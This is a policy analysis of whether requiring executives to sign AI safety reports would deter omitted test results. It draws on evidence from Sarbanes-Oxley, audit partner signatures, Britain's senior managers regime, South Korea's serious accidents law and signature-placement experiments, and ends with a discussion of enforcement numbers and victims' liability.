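By contrast, *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, by Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, found no substantial change in several measures of audit quality after the Netherlands introduced a similar rule. The study compared Dutch audits before and after the rule, using Britain, which had not introduced its rule at the same time, as a control.

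In the United States, accounting firms have had to name the lead audit partner on a public form since January 2017. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the affected companies with several control groups and found no reliable change in audit quality or fees.

The American result is the easiest to explain. The partner's name appears in a regulator's database and doesn't have to be on the audit report, so nobody has to sign anything new. Publishing the name gave outside investors new information, but the people best placed to punish a careless partner already had it. The company's audit committee knew who the partner was, and the regulator had been inspecting audits for more than a decade.

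This explanation doesn't fit the Netherlands, which had no tradition of partners signing, so the Dutch rule should have been as much of a change as the British one. It is also hard to argue that Dutch partners were already much more exposed to lawsuits, because Blay and colleagues chose Britain because its legal and accounting environment was similar.

A difference in new liability may be more important. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, the partner who signs takes on no extra civil liability. But from the same date, the Act also made it a crime, punishable by a fine, for an auditor to knowingly or recklessly include something materially misleading in an audit report. The British study may therefore have measured the combined effect of the signature and the new criminal offence. If so, the three results would be consistent with a signature having little effect unless a penalty comes with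 it. Three countries are far too few to establish this, though, and the financial crisis is another possible explanation. Britain's rule took effect during the worst of the crisis, when auditors everywhere had more reason to be cautious and companies' accruals were changing anyway. Comparing British companies with matched companies abroad corrects for this only to the extent that the crisis affected both groups in the same way.

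### Costs for companies and executives

The SEC estimated that preparing each sworn statement in 2002 would take about 25 hours. That estimate covered the statement itself and probably left out the systems a cautious executive would want before signing.

Most complaints about the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley were about the section 404 tests. Coates and Srinivasan describe the Act's direct costs as substantial and disproportionately high for smaller companies. In 2007 the auditors' regulator relaxed its standard, letting auditors focus on the most important risks and rely more on other people's work. Most companies that responded to a later SEC survey said the changes had cut their costs by 25 per cent or more a year. This supports having officers sign first and adding expensive outside testing only where it is likely to find problems.

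A signature requirement alone can raise audit fees. Carcello and Li found that British companies paid significantly more for audits after partners had to sign. The partners may have done more work, or they may have charged more for the same work because it felt riskier. Audit quality also improved, which suggests they did at least some extra work.

Critics also expected the risk to push up executives' pay, as a speaker in Cato Policy Report's *Misguided Cures Corporate Scandals* (2003) predicted. Executive pay rose in later years, but it had also risen before the Act, and it depends on share prices and competition for talent. Because the executives at these companies all certify, it isn't possible to tell from a rise in their pay how much of it compensates them for the risk of certifying.

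The evidence is better on who loses their job after an error. The SEC postponed auditors' testing of controls for companies with a market value below $75 million, and Congress later made that exemption permanent. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies just above and just below the threshold, which should be similar in most other ways. After a restatement, the exempt companies were more likely to replace their chief executive. The researchers found no such difference for finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts. They therefore think the exempt companies were making a symbolic gesture rather than punishing the person most at fault.

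On this reading, outside testing of a company's controls can protect its chief executive, because a company that has passed has less need to prove it takes the error seriously. The same could happen at an AI developer whose chief executive has signed an attestation and can cite an auditor's approval. But the study concerns small companies and an auditor's attestation, so it doesn't show how an officer's own signature affects turnover. Companies may also have kept their value below the threshold on purpose, which would make the two groups less alike.

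The broadest criticism of Sarbanes-Oxley's effects is that it made companies take fewer risks. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010), in *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking*, compared American companies with British and Canadian ones. After the Act, the American companies cut investment and research relative to the others and held more cash. Their share prices also became less volatile. The researchers suggested three reasons: the larger role for independent directors, the greater liability of directors and officers, and the rules on internal controls.

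American companies had other reasons to become cautious in 2002, including the end of the technology boom and the shock of the scandals, which affected them more than companies in Britain or Canada. Even if the Act made them more cautious, the comparison can't show which of the three provisions was responsible. Coates and Srinivasan judged the research on lost risk-taking inconclusive. Shareholders may not have objected. *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2007) found that investors had lobbied overwhelmingly for regulators to apply the Act strictly.

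Less risk-taking would also have different effects at an AI developer. If the chief executive delays a release by two weeks to repeat the failed network test, the company takes less risk, but the people who might have been attacked benefit. The loss is greater if the executive cancels a useful and fairly safe model because no one will sign for it.

### From accounts to safety disclosures

Accounting gives investigators and researchers several ways to find errors that safety reporting mostly lacks.

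| In financial reporting | How it exposes an error | In AI safety reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed accounting standards | Two accountants can often agree that a figure breaks a rule | Developers largely choose their own tests and thresholds |
| Double-entry records, which enter each transaction in two accounts | A missing sale leaves cash that nobody can explain | A missing test may leave no trace, unless computing records show it |
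| Compulsory yearly audits | An outsider examines the books even when nobody suspects a problem | California does not require an audit |
| Restatements | Anyone can count the reports that companies have had to correct | Corrections usually depend on a leak, an incident or the developer's own search |

A signature backed by the same penalty should deter less at an AI developer than in financial reporting, because a missing test is less likely to come to light than a hidden loss. But signatures may improve disclosure more at AI developers. American accounts already had standards and auditors by 2002, so a signature could improve only what those had missed. An officer at an AI developer who asks for the full list of tests may be the first senior person to see such a list.

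Share prices would be a poor measure of success, because a privately owned developer has no daily share price and investors in a listed one may not care about a failed safety test. Success would have to be measured by comparing test logs with published reports.

There may also be too few developers to study. If companies leave out 20 per cent of their failed tests and requiring a signature cuts this to 10 per cent, researchers would need, by the usual statistical standards, about 200 failed tests from before the requirement and 200 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the drop. One large developer might have that many, but the calculation assumes that each omission is a separate decision, and a single executive's policy could determine them all. With perhaps a dozen large developers in the world, researchers could mistake the effect of one new chief executive for an effect of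 the law.

Coates and Srinivasan urge policymakers to design financial rules so that researchers can measure their effects. A legislature could do this for AI by having developers keep complete test logs for a year before any officer has to sign. In the second year, the regulator could randomly choose which part of each developer's report the officer must attest to, such as the network tests at one company and the biological tests at another. Researchers could then compare the signed and unsigned parts within each company, since a new chief executive or a safety scare would affect both. The comparison would probably understate the benefit of signing, because an officer who asks about missing network tests is likely to hear about missing biological ones too.

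## Measured effects of named responsibility in other fields

Banks, building sites and tax departments also have named people who answer for what goes wrong. Their work has more in common with AI safety than earnings reporting does, but the results are harder to measure. British bankers report that personal responsibility has improved behaviour in their industry, but there is little other evidence that it has. In South Korea, where executives can go to prison after a worker's death, workplace deaths have fallen only slightly.

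### What British bankers told their regulator

In early 2020, four years after Britain began making named senior managers responsible for parts of each bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority asked 140 banks and insurers how the rules were working, and 120 replied. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that 94 per cent of the senior managers and 96 per cent of the firms saw a meaningful improvement in the industry's behaviour. Of the managers asked about their own working practices and those of close colleagues, 83 per cent reported a change for the better and 14 per cent reported none.

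These answers are weak evidence because the PRA addressed one part of the questionnaire to the manager in charge of implementing the regime and the other to the staff who run it. Few people would tell their regulator that the work they manage achieves nothing, and the PRA itself urges caution about a survey of regulated firms by their regulator. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10 per cent of about 1,500 firms. Sample size matters less than this bias, because a random sample of 120 would estimate a figure of 95 per cent to within about four points, while a larger survey of the same kinds of people would still be biased.

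In their more detailed answers, 94 per cent of the firms thought handovers between senior staff had improved, and 85 per cent thought the same of compliance and ethics training. Fewer saw improvements in the reporting of misconduct (61 per cent) or in whistleblowing procedures (47 per cent). The most widely reported improvements were in tasks that a manager can complete and file. An AI developer would benefit more from improving how bad news reaches the top, since that is how its chief executive would hear about the twentieth test.

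In a separate survey, the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, avoided part of the problem by asking bank staff whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. Those employees had less reason to overstate the regime's benefits, but the range of staff surveyed changed over the period, and the survey had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime.

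The PRA also looked for signs that firms were punishing people. In about four and a half years, it received 16 notices that a firm had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules. The system had about 7,850 senior posts, so this was roughly one notice a year for every 2,200 posts. Firms cut the bonuses of the staff responsible after nearly 400 damaging events between 2014 and 2018. But older pay rules already required such cuts, and the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to them.

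Half of the firms reported that the industry had become more averse to risk. Some blamed this partly on uncertainty about how much they had to document. In a later study, described on Oxford Law Blogs (2024), some interviewees had seen more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risks to protect themselves. The same manager could easily do both, and clearer records may serve either care or self-protection.

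### Few penalties for senior managers

British regulators have rarely punished anyone under the Senior Managers Regime. The FCA (2020) counted 34 investigations involving senior managers between March 2016 and September 2020. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports that the FCA had closed 11 of them without action and imposed one fine. The PRA had opened investigations into 26 individuals since January 2016, but most of the cases it had concluded involved conduct from before the regime.

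In 2024 the FCA reported the outcomes of 30 investigations into senior managers that it had closed since the start of 2022. Two ended in a fine or public censure, and 28 ended in no formal action. That success rate of about 7 per cent is close to the 10 per cent assumed earlier for an AI officer under investigation, although some of the 28 managers may have done nothing wrong. According to JD Supra, the PRA's £118,808 fine on a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank was only the third case that either regulator had successfully concluded against a senior manager for breaching the conduct rules. The fine on TSB's Carlos Abarca was one of the other two.

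The regulators can also use the "duty of responsibility" to act against managers who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. As of May 2026, they had not concluded any cases under it, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech* (2026).

According to City AM's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*, Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, sees the low numbers as a success and argued that standards had improved without the need for much aggressive enforcement. But the numbers would also be low if managers were misbehaving and regulators couldn't prove it. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need a measure of misconduct that doesn't depend on firms reporting themselves.

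If conduct did improve, the small chance of a fine can't explain much of it. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025) concludes that the lack of enforcement "appears to matter little", except as a signal. Managers may behave better because they know exactly what they are responsible for, or because their supervisors now ask for them by name. In an internal survey in 2019, about 70 per cent of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Fear may still play a part, because a manager can overestimate the chance of a penalty, and a long investigation can damage a career even if it ends in no action.

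### Britain's reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the British government proposed to simplify the Senior Managers & Certification Regime, and it has since kept the responsibilities of top managers while cutting much of the paperwork for staff below them. Under the certification part of the regime, firms must certify every year that less senior staff in risky jobs are fit to do them, which at large firms means thousands of assessments. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several of the 58 respondents to a government consultation called the certificate a formality that offered little assurance beyond the firms' own records. A small minority defended it, saying it reinforced those staff's sense of responsibility.

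In October 2026 the two regulators proposed to abolish these certificates and to let firms notify them of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval. They estimate that the changes would save firms about £2 billion over ten years, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026). The PRA would still approve chief executives, finance chiefs and chairs in advance. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) reports that the PRA expects about 43 per cent fewer applications for approval.

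Many of the respondents were firms that pay for the certificates, so their complaints don't prove that the certificates were useless. Still, a manager who certifies hundreds of colleagues each January probably can't inquire into many of them. An AI law that demanded sub-certifications from everyone who worked on a safety report might have the same problem. It would be better to require sub-certifications only from the few people who know about particular tests.

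A smaller change could make it harder to trace who was responsible. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to tell the regulators about changes to the documents that record each person's responsibilities. That delay is tolerable at a bank, where such roles usually change slowly. But an AI developer might release several models in six months, and an investigator would need to know who was responsible for the test log on the day of each release.

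### South Korea's prison sentences for executives

South Korea took a much harsher approach with its Serious Accidents Punishment Act, which took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 employees and in January 2024 for those with 5 to 49. If a worker dies because an executive failed to set up and run a proper safety system, the executive faces at least a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000). For serious injuries and occupational diseases, lawmakers set a maximum of seven years in prison, according to Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accident Injuries and Occupational Diseases, Up to 7 Years Imprisonment*.

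The labour ministry counted 644 deaths in the workplace accidents it investigated in 2022, 598 in 2023 and 589 in 2024. The figures that Bizhankook (2025) published for the ten largest construction companies varied far more from year to year.

| Year | Deaths at the ten largest builders | Deaths per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 17 | 0.38 |
| 2021 | 26 | 0.64 |
| 2022, the Act's first year | 27 | 0.71 |
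| 2023 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 2024 | 21 | 0.58 |

Over the whole period, average deaths fell only from 21.5 a year before the Act to about 19 afterwards, which could easily be chance. Looking only at 2022 and 2023 would make it seem that the threat of prison had cut deaths by almost two-thirds. The figures also go by the date on which officials approved compensation, so some of the deaths listed under 2022 probably happened before the Act took effect. Asia Business Daily's *113 Workers Die from Industrial Accidents at Top 10 Construction Companies* (2025) reports a government count of 113 deaths over the five years instead of 101, plus 16 more by July 2025.

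Construction starts also fell, by about 24 per cent in 2023 and 6 per cent in 2024, so Bizhankook cautions against crediting the Act with the decline in construction deaths. But the number of construction workers fell by only 0.4 per cent in 2023, so the downturn alone is unlikely to explain that year's drop in deaths at the largest builders. It also cannot explain why deaths at those builders doubled in 2024.

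In August 2025 NARS, the research service of South Korea's parliament, published an evaluation of the Act. It found no significant fall in deaths except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, Asia Business Daily reported. That fall is hard to attribute to deterrence because the Act did not apply to those workplaces for its first two years. Their owners may have prepared early, but something else may equally have made the workplaces safer. In the heading of its announcement, NARS called the law's goals "unfulfilled".

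The threat of prison was also weaker in practice than in law. Of the 1,252 cases that NARS examined, 917 were still under investigation, and those that reached court often ended in acquittal or a low sentence. But in April 2023 a court sent the head of Hankuk Steel to prison for a year, and in September 2025 a trial court sentenced the head of the battery maker Aricell to 15 years over a fire that killed 23 people. The Aricell sentence came too late to affect any of the annual figures above. South Korea's results so far are poor, but they reflect a severe penalty that courts impose slowly and rarely, so they do not show what quick and predictable prison sentences would do.

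### Safety departments and safer workplaces

The Act had a clearer effect on how companies organize themselves. About 100 days after it took effect, 45.2 per cent of companies surveyed by the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business group, had a safety and health department. By early 2023 more companies had one, but four in ten still didn't understand the law, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Year Since Implementation*. The 290 companies in the later survey had all attended an online seminar about the Act, so they were probably better informed than most.

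The law encourages this kind of response because an executive is guilty only if the company's safety system was inadequate, so the best defence is a file that shows a good one. A company can assemble that file in a few months, whereas making a building site safer may mean slowing the work or paying subcontractors more. Some of the new departments may still prevent accidents, and some of the benefits may take years to appear. An AI law that protects officers who document their inquiries would create the same incentive to produce records instead of reducing risks.

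Some South Korean lawmakers now want to put more effort into prevention. Financial News (2026) reported in January that a proposed amendment would strengthen the role of volunteers who inspect worksites for hazards, because accidents had "hardly decreased" under the threat of punishment.

The Korean evidence also has limited bearing on disclosure. The Act punishes executives after a death, which a company can't easily conceal, and doesn't require them to sign a statement about their safety systems. A missing test is easier to hide, so the deterrent could be weaker still. But adding a line to a report is far easier than making hundreds of worksites safer, so a modest threat might be enough.

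### A £5,000 penalty for a tax officer

A British law of 2009 requires large companies to name a senior accounting officer, usually the finance director. The rule generally applies to companies with annual turnover above £200 million or a balance sheet above £2 billion, counting other British companies in the same group. The officer must take reasonable steps to ensure that the company has appropriate systems for calculating its taxes. Each year the officer must certify to the tax authority whether the systems were appropriate and, if not, explain what was wrong.

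An officer who fails in the main duty pays a personal penalty of £5,000. Failing to provide the certificate, or providing one that is wrong through carelessness or dishonesty, carries another £5,000 penalty. At a company of this size, £5,000 might be a week or two of the finance director's pay. The rule should therefore achieve almost nothing if attestations work through fear of the fine, but it could still achieve a good deal if they work by making officers ask questions before signing.

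This would make the rule an excellent test, but there is little published evidence of its effects. According to the National Audit Office's *Taxing large businesses* (2026), unpaid tax from large businesses fell from 1.7 per cent of all tax due in Britain in 2005–06 to 0.7 per cent in 2023–24, a period that spans the rule's introduction. However, the tax authority also changed much else about how it dealt with these companies in those years. About half of the remaining unpaid tax comes from companies that interpret the law differently from the tax authority, and a finance director with flawless systems could still lose such a dispute.

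Some companies also appear to sign without doing the work. The accountancy firm PKF Francis Clark (2026) writes that many businesses under rules of this kind do not properly document their tax controls. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in finding this problem because it advises companies on it.

Economists with access to tax records could learn much more by comparing companies just above the £200 million threshold with those just below it. They could count the errors that inspectors later corrected, leaving out disputes about the law. If companies just above the threshold made fewer errors, the £5,000 fine would be an unlikely reason. But the researchers would still have to rule out other fears, because a finance director may worry far more about their professional reputation, or about drawing inspectors' attention to the company, than about the fine.

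### Signing at the top of a form

For several years, moving the signature to the top of a form seemed to be a simpler way to make people honest. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people were more truthful if they signed at the top, before filling in the form, than if they signed at the bottom. They suggested that signing first reminds people of their moral standards before they have a chance to lie.

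In one of the paper's laboratory experiments, people solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a form. Of those who signed at the top, 37 per cent overstated their earnings, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed at the bottom. The paper also described a field experiment in which more than 13,000 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage. Higher mileage can raise premiums, so a dishonest customer would report fewer miles. Customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 10 per cent more than those who signed at the bottom.

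In 2020 the same five researchers, joined by Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, published six new experiments, none of which found that signing at the top made people more honest. One of the six repeated an original laboratory study, this time with 1,235 people. The researchers also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had started with very different mileages, which random assignment should have prevented.

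After the insurance data was published, Data Colada, a blog about research methods, showed in August 2021 that someone had fabricated it. Real drivers' mileages cluster around typical values, with a few people driving very long distances. In this data, every distance up to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023 the blog also reported signs of tampering in one of the paper's laboratory studies.

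The experiments in this episode compared two places to put a signature, so they don't prove that signatures don't work, as opponents of attestation sometimes claim. Everyone in the insurance study signed, and nobody faced a heavier penalty for signing at the top. The participants also already knew the truth or could find it by looking at a dashboard, so signing could not prompt them to discover anything, as it might for a chief executive who hasn't heard of the twentieth test. After this episode, though, no legislature can be confident that moving the signature line to page one would improve AI safety reports.

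A US government trial came closer to testing the signature itself. In 2014, some federal suppliers reporting their sales online had to sign a box at the top of the form to confirm that their figures were accurate. Suppliers pay the government a fee based on those sales. Those who saw the box reported more sales, and the government collected about $1.6 million in extra fees in a single quarter. This suggests that asking companies to confirm a figure can change what they report, even without a new penalty. But it was one trial, and nobody checked whether the higher figures were more accurate.

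### Which setting is closest to AI

| Setting | Clarity of the standard | Frequency of checks | Penalty for the individual | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British senior managers | Low: "reasonable steps", judged case by case | Regular supervision, but few formal cases | A fine or a ban, both rare | Most firms report better conduct, and half report more risk aversion |
| South Korean executives | Mixed: a death is plain, but an adequate safety system is debatable | Mostly after an accident | Prison, though courts are often lenient | More safety departments, with little clear change in deaths |
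| British senior accounting officers | Fairly high: tax law sets what the systems must calculate | A certificate every year, plus tax inspections | £5,000 | Nobody has separated it from other causes |
| Position of a signature | High: the signer knows the answer | Almost none | None for either position | None that later experiments could confirm |
| AI safety disclosure | Low: developers choose many of their own tests | No routine inspection of test records | None under California's or New York's law | Not yet tested |

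The British senior managers are the closest match overall. Like the head of an AI developer, they run large organizations in which important facts can get lost, and a regulator has to judge whether they took reasonable steps without a detailed rulebook. The accounting officer's certificate is a better model for the document itself, because it describes the systems behind a disclosure and lets the officer admit that those systems failed. But the tax authority can check the result against a body of law, and AI regulators have no equivalent.

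An AI law might also lack the supervision that accompanies named responsibility in British banking. British regulators approve top managers before they start, meet their firms regularly, and often ask in writing which manager will deal with a particular risk. In the year to September 2020, firms withdrew 98 applications for senior posts before the Prudential Regulation Authority reached a decision, so part of any improvement may come from keeping unsuitable people out. California's regulators do none of this for AI developers. If they required a named officer to sign but never questioned that officer, they would copy the part of the British system that is easiest to write into a statute and omit the supervision that may account for much of its effect.

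## When few people sign and many bear the harm

Britain's bank supervisors oversee thousands of senior managers. An American law on AI attestations might cover only ten officers, yet a false report from one of them could expose millions of people to harm. It is harder to deter lies with so few signatories and to compensate victims when there are so many, and a remedy for one problem often does nothing for the other.

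### Forty signatures a year

Suppose a law covers five developers, each with two signatories and four releases a year, for a total of 40 signatures a year. If 5 per cent of them are false and investigators find 30 per cent of those, there will be an average of three cases every five years. If one case in ten ends in a finding of liability, the average wait for a finding is almost 17 years.

Separate scandals would probably be rarer still, because both officers sign the same report and one missing test can make both signatures false. On average, one of 20 reports a year would be false, and investigators would find no false reports in about three years out of four.

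Securities regulators oversee many more signatures. The SEC (2025) counted 8,351 registered issuers in 2023. Companies file about 6,740 annual reports a year (PolicyRisk, *SEC Extends Routine Annual Corporate Filing Form*, 2026) and about 19,400 quarterly reports (PolicyRisk, *SEC Seeks Extension for Corporate Quarterly Form 10-Q*). Two officers certify each report, which makes more than 52,000 signatures a year. At the same invented rates, investigators would find about 785 false certifications a year.

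The number of AI signatories may grow. JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models above California's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, which would mean roughly 60 new models a year. Even with two signatures on each, there would be fewer than two cases a year. Many of those models may also come from developers too small to have the full duties. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million while SB 53 was before the legislature, according to the California Assembly.

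An officer's expected penalty for lying depends on the chance that investigators will catch and prove that officer's lie, so a small number of cases doesn't by itself make lying safer. That chance could be higher at AI developers than at companies that file with the SEC, because a regulator could compare all 20 developers' reports with the test logs, while the SEC could never check 26,000 filings that way. If inspectors found 90 per cent of false signatures instead of 30 per cent, each lie would be three times as risky.

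But officers have to estimate their chance of conviction from other people's trials, and when there have been few trials, one acquittal can change that estimate a lot. Statisticians sometimes handle small samples by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. An officer who did this before any trials would put the chance of conviction at 50 per cent. After one acquittal, the estimate would fall to 33 per cent, and the expected penalty would fall by a third. After 100 trials with an even split, one more acquittal would lower the estimate only from 50 to 49.5 per cent.

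After Richard Scrushy was acquitted, other executives still had reason to worry because HealthSouth's five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. If the first AI signatory to stand trial were acquitted, there might not be another trial for years. A narrow ruling on what counts as a "test" could also stand for years, because a higher court would have no other case in which to correct it. The signatory's acquittal might still be right, and a prosecutor shouldn't bring a weak case just to keep officers nervous.

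Political protection has a similar effect. If the government considers one chief executive too useful to prosecute, the threat of prosecution no longer deters a tenth of the signatories and may no longer constrain a fifth of the developers. A president can pardon federal crimes but not state ones.

Officials with no improper motive may also avoid naming a prominent person. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, recounts that the commission on the September 11 attacks chose not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart", and that the press would have reported only the criticism of Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser at the time of the attacks. A signature makes such silence harder to defend because everyone can see who signed the report, but it doesn't force an enforcer to act.

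### Choices that no signatory made

Even if investigators caught every false statement, many of the decisions that make a model dangerous would not appear in any of them. Such decisions raise what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the "problem of many hands": when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

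Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies it to machine learning. One group at a company may choose the data and define the task, and another may choose the type of model. Developers then train many versions and keep the one that scores best on a measure they selected themselves. Others monitor the model after release. Any of these groups may rely on software or models that another company built, so the people whose choices matter may work for different companies.

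In a hypothetical case, three employees make choices that affect a model's network safeguards. An engineer makes a filter less sensitive because it keeps refusing legitimate security work. A product manager lets the model run commands on a user's computer. A tester ends each trial after eight hours because computing time is scarce. The report describes all three choices truthfully, and the chief executive signs it. An attacker then leaves the model running for three days, and it breaks into a hospital's network. The chief executive's attestation was true, and none of the three employees deserves the blame for the whole attack.

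Thompson's answer is to be more specific about what somebody is responsible for. It may be impossible to name the person who caused an oil spill, but easier to name those who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. An attestation specifies an officer's responsibility before any harm occurs. An investigator then has to decide only whether the officer signed a complete list of tests, rather than who caused the hospital attack.

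Being this specific also defeats some common excuses. Thompson discusses the official who says, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse worked for one person, it would work for everyone, and nobody would be responsible. Cooper and colleagues describe developers who excuse harmful errors as unavoidable in statistical software. That may fairly excuse a safeguard's failure, but it doesn't excuse leaving the failure out of the report.

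Still, Thompson concedes that the harm may exceed the sum of what the individuals did, even after investigators have assigned all the blame they fairly can. He would therefore appoint people to monitor how an organization works and hold them responsible if they don't correct or report its structural faults. The strong attestation partly does this, because the officer has to evaluate how test results reach the drafters. But it doesn't require anyone to consider the filter, the commands and the time limit together. The attestation could include a clause in which the officer names the person who considered them together and attaches that person's conclusions.

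### A regulator that depends on five companies

The officials who check these statements need both independence and knowledge, and Thompson warns that the two can conflict: "Knowing more may require depending more." Much of what an overseer needs to know comes from experience inside the organization or from friends who still work there. But an official who hopes for a job in the industry is less likely to judge it independently.

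With so few developers, this conflict is hard to avoid. Many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models work for the companies that build them, so a regulator will want to hire from those companies. Its staff will also need the companies' help to understand unreleased models. An AI examiner who annoys two of five developers loses 40 per cent of those possible employers, whereas a bank examiner who annoys one bank can still work for hundreds of others.

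A waiting period before officials can join a developer would reduce the temptation, but it would also make the regulator's jobs less attractive to the experts it needs. Publishing the reasons for closing each case might have smaller drawbacks. If an official decided that the missing twentieth test was immaterial, outside experts could judge whether the decision was reasonable.

### Why investors can sue and most victims can't

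When a listed company corrects a lie, its share price often falls, and the fall helps measure the harm. If the price drops from $100 to $90, someone who bought 1,000 shares because of the lie has lost about $10,000, and investors who bought 50 million shares at the inflated price have lost about $500 million between them. Lawyers can estimate these losses from trading records and combine the claims in one class action. The investors don't need to have read the false statement, because American courts since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) have let them presume that the market price reflected it.

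No market price measures the harm from a false safety report. Imagine that an attacker uses a model to disrupt card payments for an afternoon, and 100 million people each lose $10 in late fees and wasted time. The total is $1 billion, twice what the investors lost, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $10. A class action could combine these claims too, but if finding and paying each person cost $4, administration would cost $400 million. The court would also have to decide whether the claims had enough in common, since some customers would have paid their bills late anyway.

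Legal costs can also defeat larger claims. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that people often use AI for legal help because they can't afford a lawyer. If the advice harms them, they need a lawyer to sue, and the AI provider's terms of service may limit what they can recover.

Victims must also prove causation, which is much harder when they sue over the report than when they sue over the model. Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that something is more likely than not, so if there is a 60 per cent chance that the payment attack would have failed without the model, a suit over the harmful release could succeed. But a suit over the missing test also depends on whether an honest report would have led someone to prevent the attack. If the chance of that is 40 per cent, the combined chance is only 24 per cent, which is below that standard.

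Even that may be generous, because the company might have released the model anyway. In most suits over a false statement, the claimant must also have relied on it, and a shopper whose card stopped working has probably never heard of a transparency report.

The developer can also blame the attacker. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will deny liability when a user "jailbreaks" a model, or gets around its safeguards. It proposes allowing this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that companies don't benefit from weak security. There is a precedent in nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues explain that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if security was inadequate. A developer whose staff had seen the safeguards fail in the twentieth test could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable. Evidence of that test would help the victim, so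 the developer has another reason to hide it.

All of this gets harder as time passes. If the attack comes two years after the report, the developer may have released eight more models, the officer may have left, and the victims may be unable to tell which model the attacker used.

People also can't easily sue before the harm occurs. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them lacked standing to sue for damages in federal court because the agency had not sent their misleading reports to anyone. A person who is merely at greater risk because of a hidden test result would face much the same obstacle. State courts can be more open to such claims, but a person who hasn't yet lost anything can recover little.

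### A catastrophe larger than an officer's fortune

A victim who overcomes all these obstacles may still find that the officer can't pay. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why such defendants have less incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

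In Shavell's model, care costs *x*, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm *H*, the best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*. A person who seeks only to maximize expected wealth, and whose assets *y* are less than *H*, instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*, so the lower *y* is, the less care that person takes.

Suppose that, for an AI officer, *y* is $100 million and *H* is $10 billion. Delaying a release would halve the chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, preventing $100 million of expected harm, but cost the officer a $1.5 million bonus. If the officer is liable for any catastrophe, regardless of fault, the delay reduces their expected liability from $2 million to $1 million. That reduction is smaller than the bonus, so a selfish officer releases the model on time.

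Shavell shows that the problem is less severe if only careless people are liable. If the law treated the delay as reasonable care, an officer who waited would owe nothing even if the catastrophe happened. Waiting would cut the officer's expected loss from $2 million to zero, which is worth giving up the bonus. Besides fairness, this is a reason to prefer a negligence standard for officers. But that standard can leave a victim with nothing when everyone was careful.

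An officer's limited wealth matters less when the penalty is for the false statement itself, because the penalty then has to outweigh only what the officer gains from lying. But a fine of that size is too small to cover large losses, such as the cost of rebuilding a hospital.

### Remedies for each limit

The two limits are worse together. If the SEC declines to pursue a false financial report, investors can still sue. If the regulator and the investors each have an independent 50 per cent chance of acting, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of them will. After a false safety report, the chance may stay at 50 per cent because nobody besides the regulator has a claim worth bringing.

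| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the false statement before any harm occurs | Causation, delay, and victims who never read the report | A small number of cases, and victims without compensation |
| Let public officials enforce the law | Losses too small for anyone to sue over | Dependence on officials who may be close to the developers |
| Reward whistleblowers | Facts that only a few employees know | A small number of signatories, and true reports about dangerous models |
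| Require more people to sign | Choices made below the top | Harm from choices that were each reasonable, and victims without compensation |
| Make the company liable for harm, with insurance | Compensation | Harm beyond the company's assets and insurance, and executives who don't fear a company penalty |

Punishing the false statement is the most useful of these for an attestation law. A week after the release, a regulator could compare the twenty tests in the log with the nineteen in the report and bring a case without finding a victim. The officer made the same decision whether or not an attacker later exploited the weakness, so a law that applies only after a disaster makes the punishment depend on luck. Some people will still think it harsh to fine an officer when nobody was hurt.

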